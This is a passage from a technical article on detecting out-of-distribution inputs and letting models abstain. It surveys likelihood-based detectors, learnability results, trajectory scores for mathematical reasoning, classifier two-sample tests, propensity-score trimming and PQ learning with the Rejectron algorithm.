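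Their objection assumes that enough data from P would determine the model's answers on every input. This is plausible for one linear layer but false for the remainder task, where rules A and B fit any number of short strings equally well. Networks trained on such strings can still differ on longer ones. Given their error rates, the seed-46 and seed-47 networks of Goo and colleagues must disagree on more than half of the 80-digit strings, but on at most 4% of the 40-digit ones. Ensemble disagreement would have flagged many of the long strings, unless the training runs all made the same mistakes.

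Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability was 77% for a standard ResNet-50 and 56% for ViT-G/14, a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with ViT-G/14's features, the oracle's error was above 5%. Combining feature and logit scores helped on only some sets.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar data

A generative model trained on P estimates how probable an input is under P, which seems closer to what a detector should measure. But such models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, a finding that Li and colleagues credit to Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), among others.

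One cause is that the most probable single point of a distribution can be unlike anything the distribution produces. Suppose P draws 1,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. Their squares almost always add up to about 1,000, so P will practically never produce anything close to 1,000 zeros. But an input of 1,000 zeros has a density about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical draw, so a detector that flags low density would accept it.

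We could instead check whether an input is *typical*, here by testing whether the squares of its values add up to about 1,000. This catches the zeros. But the result depends on which property we choose to test. Li and colleagues point out that we could equally well test whether the average is close to 0, and the zeros would pass.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is unfamiliar are proportional to *p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x*), and even a perfect model of P gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Likelihood under the true distribution flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags larger numbers and does better, with an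 AUROC of about 0.92.

In tests on real images, they also found that fitting the familiar data better does not always help a model detect unfamiliar data. When they made a generative model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data less well, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Among models trained on celebrity faces, those with a better fit were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

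The level of detail a model tracks also affects the likelihoods it assigns. If a training set is half dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half cats, spread evenly over 10, a model that tracks breeds will make each dog look 100 times less probable than each cat. That difference doesn't help it spot an airplane. For hard problems, the relevant differences would be those that affect whether the model can solve them, and nothing makes a likelihood depend on these in particular.

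### When detection is learnable

Detection works in some settings, and theorists have asked what conditions it needs. Fang, Li and colleagues posed the question formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). The learner trains only on examples from a distribution P and is then tested on a mixture of P and an unknown distribution Q. Detection is *learnable* for a collection of (P, Q) pairs if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error on every pair as the number of training examples grows.

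Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible over the collection of all pairs, because P and Q may overlap. If both can produce an input, the learner cannot tell which one did, and it has no data on how often Q produces that input. Requiring P and Q to be separate is not enough either. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, separate distributions are learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

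The number of possible digital inputs is always finite, but it can be far too large for a training set to cover. The remainder task, for example, has about 9 × 10²⁷ different 40-digit strings. A practical detector therefore has to assess new inputs by their similarity to the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more hopeful results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by letting the number of examples needed depend on P, instead of requiring one number that suffices for every P. Disjoint supports are still not enough, because any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of P and Q. But detection is learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates the two supports, or if the supports are disjoint and one of the distributions has a smooth enough density.

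When a minimum distance is assumed, their method accepts an input only if no Q that fits the assumptions could have produced it. This makes it a nearest-neighbour detector, which accepts inputs within τ of a training example and declines the rest. It never accepts an input from Q, and it declines fewer inputs from P as the training set grows. If the support of P also has a known maximum width, the number of training examples needed can be fixed in advance.

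So a developer needs a measure of distance that puts the hard problems far from the easy ones. In the remainder task, the number of digits works. A 41-digit string is one digit longer than the longest training string, so any threshold below one digit flags it. For most other problems, nobody knows a measure that works as well.

### Unfamiliarity or error?

Detectors do well on some benchmarks, especially when the inputs are very different from the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have favourable properties that the worst-case theorems ignore. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training images. But benchmark success only shows that a detector can recognise data from a different source, while a user who relies on a model's answers mostly wants to know which ones are wrong.

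*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that most work on OOD detection for classifiers says it aims to catch failures, but tests whether the method detects a shift in the data. It argues that when a classifier's errors matter, researchers should score detectors on how well they catch those errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) also treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers as separate goals.

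*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) tested OOD methods and found them poorly suited to detecting failures. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that several other studies found the same.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also detects errors when those inputs belong to new classes. A classifier trained only on cats and trucks is wrong about every airplane, so flagging airplanes prevents errors. Hard problems are usually different, because a correct answer exists and the model may find it. Scores that work well on new classes may therefore reject many correct answers when the new inputs differ in difficulty instead.

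*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer, since it is often unclear which distribution an input should belong to. It instead defines the term by the performance of all the models that a given training setup might produce. An input is not in-distribution if only one lucky model handles it well. By this standard, 80-digit strings would be out-of-distribution for Goo and colleagues' design, even though the seed-47 network gets most of them right.

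This definition is more useful than one based on inputs alone, but applying it requires knowing the correct answers. If nobody can label the hard problems, a developer can still measure how well a detector separates hard inputs from easy ones, but not how well it catches errors on the hard ones. This is a reason to keep unfamiliarity as a warning sign, but not as an estimate of the error rate.

### Mathematical problems

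It is hard to say what P is for a large language model. Companies often keep the training text secret, and Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) add in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that computing the usual feature averages over so much text is impractical. A problem that looks new may also break down into steps that the model has memorized. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) concludes that, on standard natural-language tasks, nobody can robustly measure how well a modern model reasons outside its training distribution. It therefore uses an artificial benchmark built from Boolean circuits.

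Researchers can also define P themselves by fine-tuning a model on a chosen dataset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. They first showed why ordinary feature distances do badly. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to have similar embeddings. Wang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the embeddings of three expressions with that of the sum 2+3+4. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

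| Expression | Similarity to 2+3+4 |
|---|---|
| 8−0+9 | 0.65 |
| 234×2+345×4+456×4−243×3 | 0.78 |
| x²·y³·x⁴ | 0.83 |

The easy sum was the least similar, probably because it shares the fewest symbols with 2+3+4. Wang and colleagues also tried to detect each of five areas of MATH, a collection of competition problems, using the embeddings of another area. The AUROC was close to 0.5 in nearly half of the pairings. For example, it was 0.51 for precalculus when algebra was the familiar area.

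Answers are even harder to tell apart than questions. A sum and an integral can both equal 4, and mathematical answers use few distinct symbols. In one set of easy arithmetic problems, the answers contained about 16,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but only 14 different ones.

#### Following the computation through the layers

Wang and colleagues therefore looked at how the model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on 360 arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith dataset. In the later layers, the representation mostly stabilised for familiar problems but kept changing for unfamiliar ones.

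Their *TV Score* (for "trajectory volatility") measures this. At each layer *l*, it averages the model's internal representations over the answer's tokens and computes the Mahalanobis distance *d*ₗ between that average and the training examples. With *L* layers, the score is the average jump between neighbouring layers:

TV = (1/*L*) × sum of |*d*ₗ − *d*ₗ₋₁| over *l* = 1 to *L*

They tested it on MATH, which is very different from MultiArith, and on five closer datasets of arithmetic word problems.

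| AUROC with Llama2-7B | MATH | Closer datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Distance between question embeddings | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Best of the five older methods | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| TV Score | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The result on the closer datasets is more relevant because those problems look much like the training problems. It shows that a model's internal computation can reveal a difference that other scores miss because the wording is similar. The evidence is narrow, though, since it comes from one small training set and two models that are now old.

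The score does not seem to measure difficulty. With a threshold chosen using both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples, it flagged 94% of the MATH algebra problems, but also 96% of the SingleOp problems. SingleOp problems take one arithmetic operation, while the MultiArith problems used for training take several operations. A system that abstained on every flagged problem would therefore decline problems simpler than the ones it was trained on.

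Wang and colleagues also checked whether the score was related to correct answers. The rank correlations for the two models were between 0.12 and 0.16, roughly twice those of the older methods. A Spearman correlation of 0.15 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.59 for picking out the correct answers if half of the answers were right, and about 0.64 if a tenth were. Both are far below the 0.93 and 0.99 for recognizing the source of the problem.

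#### Length and reversed rankings

Datasets often differ in ways unrelated to difficulty, such as text length, which Saghir (2026) examined in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. The study used small language models and data such as spam, toxic messages and irony, not mathematics. One trajectory-based score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. A version of the TV Score computed from the input instead of the answer rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on the same task, but stayed below 0.5 on toxic chats and hate speech.

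Matching by length is a sensible check if length is incidental to the shift. In the remainder task, the strings are unfamiliar because they are long, so matching by length would remove the shift itself.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than normal ones. On hate speech, Saghir's own distance score had an AUROC of 0.444 after length matching, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached 0.644 with the same features. This happens because a group's average squared distance from the training data is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. Suppose the normal messages have a centre at distance 0 and a spread of 9, while the hateful ones have a centre at squared distance 4 and a spread of 3. The average squared distance is then 7 for the hateful messages and 9 for the normal ones,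 so the hateful messages tend to look more familiar.

Such reversals depend on the task. Saghir rechecked ten earlier evaluations and found five results clearly above chance, five inconclusive ones and no further clear reversal. But hard problems on one narrow topic could form a tight cluster of this kind, and a developer with only easy problems would not know that the ranking had flipped.

#### Scores aimed at wrong answers

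Liu and colleagues changed the target and used OOD scores to find wrong answers. One of their scores measures how far the features are from the point where the model's preferred next token would change. For the preferred token *a* and an alternative *b*, with weight vectors *w* and offsets *c* in the last layer, this distance is approximately

|(*w*ₐ − *w*_b) · *z* + *c*ₐ − *c*_b| / ‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖

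They divide it by the distance between the features and the average training feature, then average over likely alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. On GSM8K and AquA, two sets of mathematical word problems, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78 for two small models, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the best older method in each comparison. The advantage was smaller on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

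Liu and colleagues could not obtain the real training average, so they estimated it from the weights of the last layer. For one of the two models the estimate is zero, so the score involves no comparison with training data and is in effect a confidence score. They tested the score within one dataset at a time, so it may still have the problem that Kamath and colleagues had when they used a single threshold for both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

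## What does it show if a classifier can tell easy problems from hard ones?

If a classifier can tell easy problems from hard ones better than chance, the two sets come from different distributions. A model trained on the easy problems may still solve the hard ones. Such a classifier needs a batch of unlabelled problems from Q, as does the oracle of Li and colleagues.

### The classifier two-sample test

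Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this idea into a statistical test with five steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of problems from P and Q, and label each with its source, 0 for P and 1 for Q. The test does not use the answers to the problems.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
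4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If P and Q are the same, each held-out prediction is right with probability 1/2, so the accuracy over *n* held-out problems is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√*n*).

Suppose the held-out part has 400 problems, half from each source, and the classifier gets 60% right. The standard deviation of a chance score is 1/(2√400) = 0.025, so the result is 4 standard deviations above chance. If P and Q were the same, a score this high would occur less than once in 20,000 tests. The test needs held-out problems because a flexible classifier can memorize its training problems, which would let it separate even two random halves of a single set.

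The test can also miss a real difference. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate probability of detection as

Φ((ε√*n* − *z*/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is 1.645 if the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would reveal the difference in 64% of tests with 400 held-out problems, but in only 26% of tests with 100. Moving problems from the training part to the held-out part increases *n* but may produce a worse classifier, which reduces ε.

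In one set of experiments, a small neural network separated conference papers on deep learning from papers on Bayesian methods in every trial, using about 200 held-out papers. When both sets contained papers on Bayesian methods, it falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the test unsuitable for small samples because of the split. It adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic, since a correct prediction counts the same whether the classifier gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities instead.

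High accuracy can be misleading when the samples are unequal in size. With 9,900 easy problems and 100 hard ones, a classifier that labels everything "easy" is 99% accurate. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests moving the cut-off at which the classifier switches labels.

### Accuracy and distance

The accuracy also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance between P and Q. Let *A* be the set of problems that the classifier assigns to Q. With equal numbers from each source, its accuracy is

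½ *Q*(*A*) + ½ (1 − *P*(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*))

The best classifier uses the *A* that maximizes *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*), and that maximum is the total variation distance. Its accuracy is therefore (1 + distance)/2. An accuracy of 60% suggests a distance of at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Allowing for sampling error in the 400 predictions, the distance is at least about 0.12 with 95% confidence.

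A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance between P and Q, because a better classifier might separate them more accurately. Suppose P produces digit strings whose sum is divisible by 5 and Q produces strings of the same lengths whose sum is not. No string can come from both, so the distance is 1, but a classifier that uses only length will perform at chance. Accuracy near 50% may therefore mean that P and Q are close, or that the classifier is too weak or has too little data.

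High accuracy does not prove that the supports are disjoint either. In the remainder task, the distance between P and a Q of 40-digit strings is 0.975, so a classifier can be at most 98.75% accurate, even though P can produce every string in Q. A developer might see no mistakes in a few dozen held-out predictions.

The accuracy also doesn't show how the difference is spread over individual problems. Suppose 80% of the hard batch comes from P and 20% consists of problems that P never produces. The distance is 0.2, so the best accuracy is 60%. Now suppose the batch contains the same two kinds of problem as the training data, but in proportions of 40 to 60 instead of 60 to 40. The best accuracy is again 60%. The model has a reason to decline a fifth of the first batch, but every problem in the second is of a familiar kind. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to look at the classifier's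 output for each problem.

### Density ratios and trimming

Let *s*(*x*) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that problem *x* came from Q. If *p* and *q* are the densities of P and Q, and the training pool is balanced, the ideal value is *s* = *q*/(*p* + *q*). Rearranging gives the density ratio:

*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = *s*(*x*)/(1 − *s*(*x*))

A score of 0.5 means that *x* is equally likely under P and Q. At a score of 0.8, *x* is 4 times as likely under Q as under P, rising to 9 times at 0.9 and 99 times at 0.99. If the pool is unbalanced, the right-hand side needs multiplying by the number of P-examples divided by the number of Q-examples.

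This leads to an abstention rule called *trimming*, which declines every problem that scores above some limit. A developer can apply it to a batch by splitting the batch into parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the others.

Suppose the limit is 0.9. Then every problem the model answers is at most 9 times as likely under Q as under P. Under covariate shift, the share of Q-problems the model answers wrongly is at most 9 times its error rate on P. If the model gets 1% of easy problems wrong, it answers at most 9% of Q-problems wrongly.

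The rule also declines at most about 11% of easy problems. Every declined problem is more than 9 times as likely under Q as under P, so the declined problems together have a probability of at most 1/9 under P. Lowering the limit to 0.8 reduces the bound on wrong answers to 4% but allows the rule to decline up to 25% of easy problems.

These figures assume that the estimated ratio is right, and it is hardest to estimate where P produces few examples. Raising the score from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the ratio by about ten. Trimming is less sensitive to such errors than reweighting, because it depends only on whether a score is above or below the limit. But if a weak classifier misses the relevant difference, *s*(*x*) may stay near 0.5 on problems that P never produces, and the model will answer them. A good classifier gives every 80-digit string a score close to 1, so the model abstains on all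 of them, however well it would have done.

### Propensity scores

Statisticians use the same kind of score to estimate a treatment's effect without a randomized experiment, by comparing treated people with untreated people who have similar characteristics. The *propensity score* is the probability that a person with given characteristics received the treatment. It corresponds to *s*(*x*), with untreated people as P and treated people as Q. When a person's score is close to 1, almost everyone similar was treated, so there are few untreated people to compare that person with.

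Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, worked out which people to exclude to get the most precise estimate. They found that discarding everyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9 is a good approximation for a wide range of distributions. In the simplest case, a person with score *e* adds to the variance in proportion to 1/(*e*(1 − *e*)), which is 4 at a score of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 101 at 0.01 or 0.99. Removing people with extreme scores can therefore improve precision even though it shrinks the sample.

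Their working paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), applied the method to a well-known dataset on labour-market programmes. It dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people, because most of the untreated people were very different from the treated ones. By the paper's calculations, this lowered the variance by a factor of 160,000. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews four decades of work on such data and concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimation method.

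The title *Moving the Goalposts* refers to a drawback of trimming, which is that the estimate then describes only the people who remain. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) therefore splits the average effect into parts inside and outside the overlap region, and quantifies the uncertainty where there is little overlap. Similarly, a bound on the errors of a model that declines some problems doesn't cover how it would have done on them.

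Only the upper limit of the 0.1 to 0.9 rule matters for abstention. A problem with a score below 0.1 is much more typical of the training data than of Q, so there is no reason to decline it. The upper limit need not be 0.9, since Crump and colleagues chose that value to reduce variance, not to keep wrong answers below a particular rate.

### Overlap with many features

Trimming is useful only if enough of Q overlaps with P. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that such overlap becomes less plausible as the number of features grows. They study *strict overlap*, which requires every input's score to lie between η and 1 − η for some positive η. Under this condition, even the best classifier is wrong with probability at least η on every input, so its accuracy is at most 1 − η.

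A classifier can tell easy problems from hard ones almost perfectly even when no single feature differs much between them, because small differences add up. Suppose each problem has many independent yes/no features, and each feature is "yes" for 45% of easy problems and 55% of hard ones. A classifier that uses one feature is 55% accurate. One that counts the "yes" features is about 84% accurate with 100 features and 99.9% accurate with 1,000.

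D'Amour and colleagues make this precise with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the density ratio. With balanced groups, strict overlap keeps it below

(1 − 2η) × log((1 − η)/η)

however many features there are. For η = 0.1, this limit is about 1.76. Each independent feature in the example adds about 0.02, so strict overlap at this level is impossible with more than 87 of them. As the number of features grows, the average amount of new information per feature must shrink towards zero for strict overlap to hold.

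They also showed that if the trimmed sample must have scores between η and 1 − η, at most (1 − accuracy)/η of the pooled sample remains, where the accuracy is that of the best classifier. The classifier errs with probability at least η on each remaining input, so the remaining share times η cannot exceed its total error rate. At 99% accuracy and η = 0.1, at most 10% of the sample remains. A similar argument shows that, at the same accuracy, a model using the one-sided abstention rule with a limit of 0.9 can answer at most 18% of the hard problems.

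A written problem has thousands of features that might reveal its source, including vocabulary, notation, topic, length and formatting. The groups can still overlap if these features are strongly correlated or if only a few of them carry information about the source. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove features that identify the group but aren't needed for a valid comparison. For mathematics problems, an engineer might standardize the formatting before training the classifier.

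Removing features can also hide what makes a problem hard. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the tension in causal studies. Measuring more characteristics usually makes it more plausible that the comparison is fair, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap. The same tension arises under covariate shift. The full text of a problem may determine the correct answer even if a summary, such as its length and topic, does not. Two sets of problems can match on the summary while the model does much worse on one of them.

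### Differences that do no harm

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested how quickly such methods detect shifts in two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating images, removing one class or making other changes, and varied the strength of the change and the share of images it affected. One method was a classifier two-sample test. Another ran the images through an ordinary label classifier and tested whether the distribution of each softmax output differed on the new images. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected.

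| Number of test images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Test on softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The two-sample test has to learn the difference from half of the images, while the other test uses an existing classifier. The size of the shift also mattered. The softmax test detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

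Some of the detectable shifts were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a label classifier on COIL-100, which contains photographs of objects from all sides, using only views from 0 to 175 degrees. Their tests detected a shift in the views from 180 to 355 degrees, but the classifier did equally well on them. They found a highly significant shift even between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes are drawn at slightly different angles, but it did not hurt accuracy.

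A difference in length can also be harmless. A classifier can perfectly separate 100-digit sums from sums of up to 40 digits, yet Zhou and colleagues' best transformer got nearly all of the longer sums right. Even a tiny difference is statistically significant in a large enough sample, so a low p-value is a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy will drop.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a shift is harmful by labelling the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to Q and checking the model's answers on them. In their experiments, this needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were inputs. They concede that having someone who can supply correct labels is a strong assumption, and for hard problems there may be no such person. They also stress that their method compares whole sets and cannot decide whether any one input is out-of-distribution, although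 it can rank inputs by how typical they are of Q.

With more labels from Q, a developer can also find out why accuracy fell. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a source classifier to find the inputs that P and Q share, then splits the fall into three parts. One comes from a larger share of familiar but difficult inputs, another from changes in the correct answers, and the third from inputs that were rare or absent in training. The paper's motivating example is a model that was trained to predict employment in West Virginia, where it is 70% accurate, but is only 61% accurate in Maryland. If most of the fall came from the third part, the developer could respond by surveying the kinds of people who are rare in the West Virginia data. The developer can't measure these parts without labels from Q, and an 80-digit string has no counterpart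 in P to compare it with.

### Tests that look for harm

Two more recent tests are designed to ignore harmless shifts without using labels from Q. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron algorithm into a test called the Detectron. It measures how easily a similar model can make different predictions from the deployed model on the new inputs while still fitting the training data.

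1. Train a new classifier of the same type to give correct answers on the labelled P-examples and to disagree with the deployed model on the batch from Q. Disagreements carry so little weight that contradicting the whole batch is worth less than getting one extra P-example right.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two now disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat this up to five times and record the share of the batch that was contradicted.
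3. Do the same with fresh batches of equal size from P, 100 times in all, to find out how much disagreement arises without a shift.
4. Report a shift if the disagreement on Q is higher than in 95% of those runs.

A variant measures how spread out the classifiers' combined predictions are, instead of counting disagreements. Ginsberg and colleagues tried both tests on three shifts that had lowered the original models' accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs with the same classes as CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the heart disease records come from several health systems. The table shows how often each test detected the shift from 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at a 5% false alarm rate.

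| Dataset | Classifier two-sample test | Detectron (spread variant) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 3%, 4%, 4% | 35%, 56%, 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 11%, 59%, 59% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| Heart disease | 15%, 51%, 98% | 45%, 88%, 100% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two-sample test detected the shift no more often than its false alarm rate, although the shift was harmful. Here, chance accuracy clearly reflects a weak test rather than the absence of a difference. The Detectron also gave some information about individual inputs. As more new classifiers were added, the model's accuracy rose on the inputs that none of them contradicted, which suggests that the model had got many of the contradicted inputs wrong.

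However, a network can be right on inputs where another network could disagree with it. In the remainder task, a new network could probably learn to match the deployed network on short strings and contradict it on long ones. The test would then flag the 80-digit strings even for the seed-47 network, which gets most of them right. The test detects that the training data leave the answers open, which is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how often the network is wrong. It can also miss harmful shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues found that after too much training, the new classifiers contradict the deployed one on nearly everything, including fresh inputs from P, so the contrast between those and shifted inputs disappears.

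The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues estimates accuracy directly. A developer trains a simple model on labelled examples from P to predict whether the classifier's answer is correct, using signals such as the top softmax probability and the energy. The filter then compares the average prediction on a labelled test set from P with the average on the user's unlabelled data.

The test starts from the assumption that accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than a chosen margin. It returns "suitable" only if there is strong evidence against this assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. When the sample is too small, the classifier two-sample test tends to suggest that nothing has changed, while this test returns "inconclusive". That is the better default for someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

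Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 experiments on FMoW, a set of satellite images from different years and regions. They set the margin to zero, so that any loss of accuracy made the classifier unsuitable. In the 8,400 experiments where accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points, the filter never returned "suitable". When the loss was smaller, it occasionally returned "suitable" by mistake. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher than on the test set, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time.

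The filter works only if its predictions of correctness are about as reliable on Q as on P. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, a filter that relied only on BERT's softmax score would overestimate accuracy by about 35 points on unfamiliar questions answered with a score of 0.6. Pouget and colleagues propose measuring this kind of error on a small labelled sample from the user and correcting the margin by it. If the margin is 5 points and the filter overestimates accuracy by 35 points on the user's data but makes no error on the test data, the corrected margin is 5 − 35 = −30. Predicted accuracy would then have to be 30 points higher on the user's data than on the test data for the filter to classify the model as suitable.

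## What can be guaranteed once the model is allowed to abstain?

A model that must answer every input may be wrong on half of Q or more, as in the remainder task with rules A and B. If the model may abstain, theorists can bound its wrong answers for every Q, even one that shares no inputs with P. To do so, they have to assume that the true rule belongs to a class of rules the learner knows in advance.

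### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning for yes/no questions under covariate shift. The learner receives *n* labelled inputs from P and *n* unlabelled inputs from Q. It also knows a class *C* of candidate rules that contains the true rule *f*. It returns a predictor *h* and a set *S* of inputs to answer, and two probabilities measure the result:

- The *rejection rate on P* is the probability that an input drawn from P lies outside S.
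- The *error rate on Q* is the probability that an input drawn from Q lies inside S and *h* answers it wrongly.

A PQ learner can bring the sum of the two below any chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every *f* in *C*. The examples and computing time it needs must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Users care about how much of Q the model declines, but no learner can be guaranteed to answer much of Q, because Q might consist entirely of inputs whose labels the training data don't determine. The guarantee instead limits rejections under P. With no limit on rejections, a learner could avoid every error by declining everything. The limit on P prevents this by requiring the model to answer problems like those in its training data.

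### How Rejectron works

Let *C* contain every rule that answers "yes" inside one interval on a line and "no" outside it. Suppose the training data have "no" at 1 and 2, "yes" at 4, 5 and 6, and "no" at 9 and 10. Rejectron then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a rule *h* to the training labels, for example "yes" from 4 to 6.
2. Find another rule *c* in the class that agrees with *h* on every training input but differs from it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. Here *c* might answer "yes" from just above 2 to just below 9.
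3. If *c* differs from *h* on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which *h* and *c* differ, which here means those between 2 and 4 and those between 6 and 9. Then return to step 2.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The resulting model answers inputs at both 5.5 and 50, although 50 is far from anything in the training data, because every interval that fits the labels includes 5.5 and excludes 50. A nearest-neighbour detector would probably flag the input at 50, because it measures distance from the training data and not disagreement between the intervals that fit the labels.

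Rejectron uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide what to reject. Rejecting every input on which some rule that fits the training data disagrees with *h* can make the model useless, even when P and Q are identical. For example, if all the training labels are "no", an interval of "yes" could lie in any gap between two neighbouring training points, so the model would reject every new input. With Rejectron, the model answers "no" everywhere if the test inputs are spread out, because each gap then contains only a few of them and no single interval can cause many errors. If many test inputs fall in one gap, Rejectron rejects that gap.

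In the remainder task, the outcome depends on the class *C*. If *C* contains both rule A and rule B, Rejectron abstains on all the long strings. If A is the only rule in *C* that fits the short strings, Rejectron answers all the long ones. The choice of class therefore plays the same role as the odds between A and B in Dong and colleagues' argument, and the short strings don't determine either one.

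The program that found *h* can also carry out step 2. An engineer can make *n* + 1 copies of each training input, labelled with the answer of *h*, and add one copy of each accepted test input, labelled with the opposite answer. A rule that contradicts *h* on even one training input makes at least *n* + 1 errors, more than it could avoid by contradicting *h* on all *n* test inputs. The rule that best fits this dataset is therefore the *c* that Rejectron needs.

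### Why the errors stay low

The true rule *f* fits the training labels, so it is a candidate in every round. If *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it still accepts, *f* would differ from *h* on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. When the algorithm stops, the model therefore answers at most a share ε of the test inputs wrongly, even though nobody knows which candidate is *f*.

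Rejectron never rejects a training input, because *h* and every *c* agree on all of them. The set S therefore contains all *n* training inputs. Since S also depends on only a limited number of rules, it probably contains nearly all of P, so Rejectron rejects few inputs from P.

The *VC dimension* *d* measures how complex the class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, *d* is 2, because an interval can produce all four labellings of two points but can't answer "yes", "no", "yes" on three points in a row. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the rejection rate is of order *d*/(*n*ε). A smaller ε reduces the errors but allows more rounds, which raises this bound. The bounds on errors and rejections balance when ε is of order √(*d*/*n*).

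The precise theorem sets

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε\*. The factor of 2 accounts for generalizing from the given test inputs to new inputs from Q.

With *d* = 10, *n* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.0988 and the second is 0.0005, so the theorem guarantees at most about 10% rejection on P and 20% error on Q. To lower the error bound to 1%, a developer would need about 60 million labelled examples. If *d* were a million, which is plausible for a small neural network, the developer would need about 20 billion examples to get even the 10% and 20% bounds.

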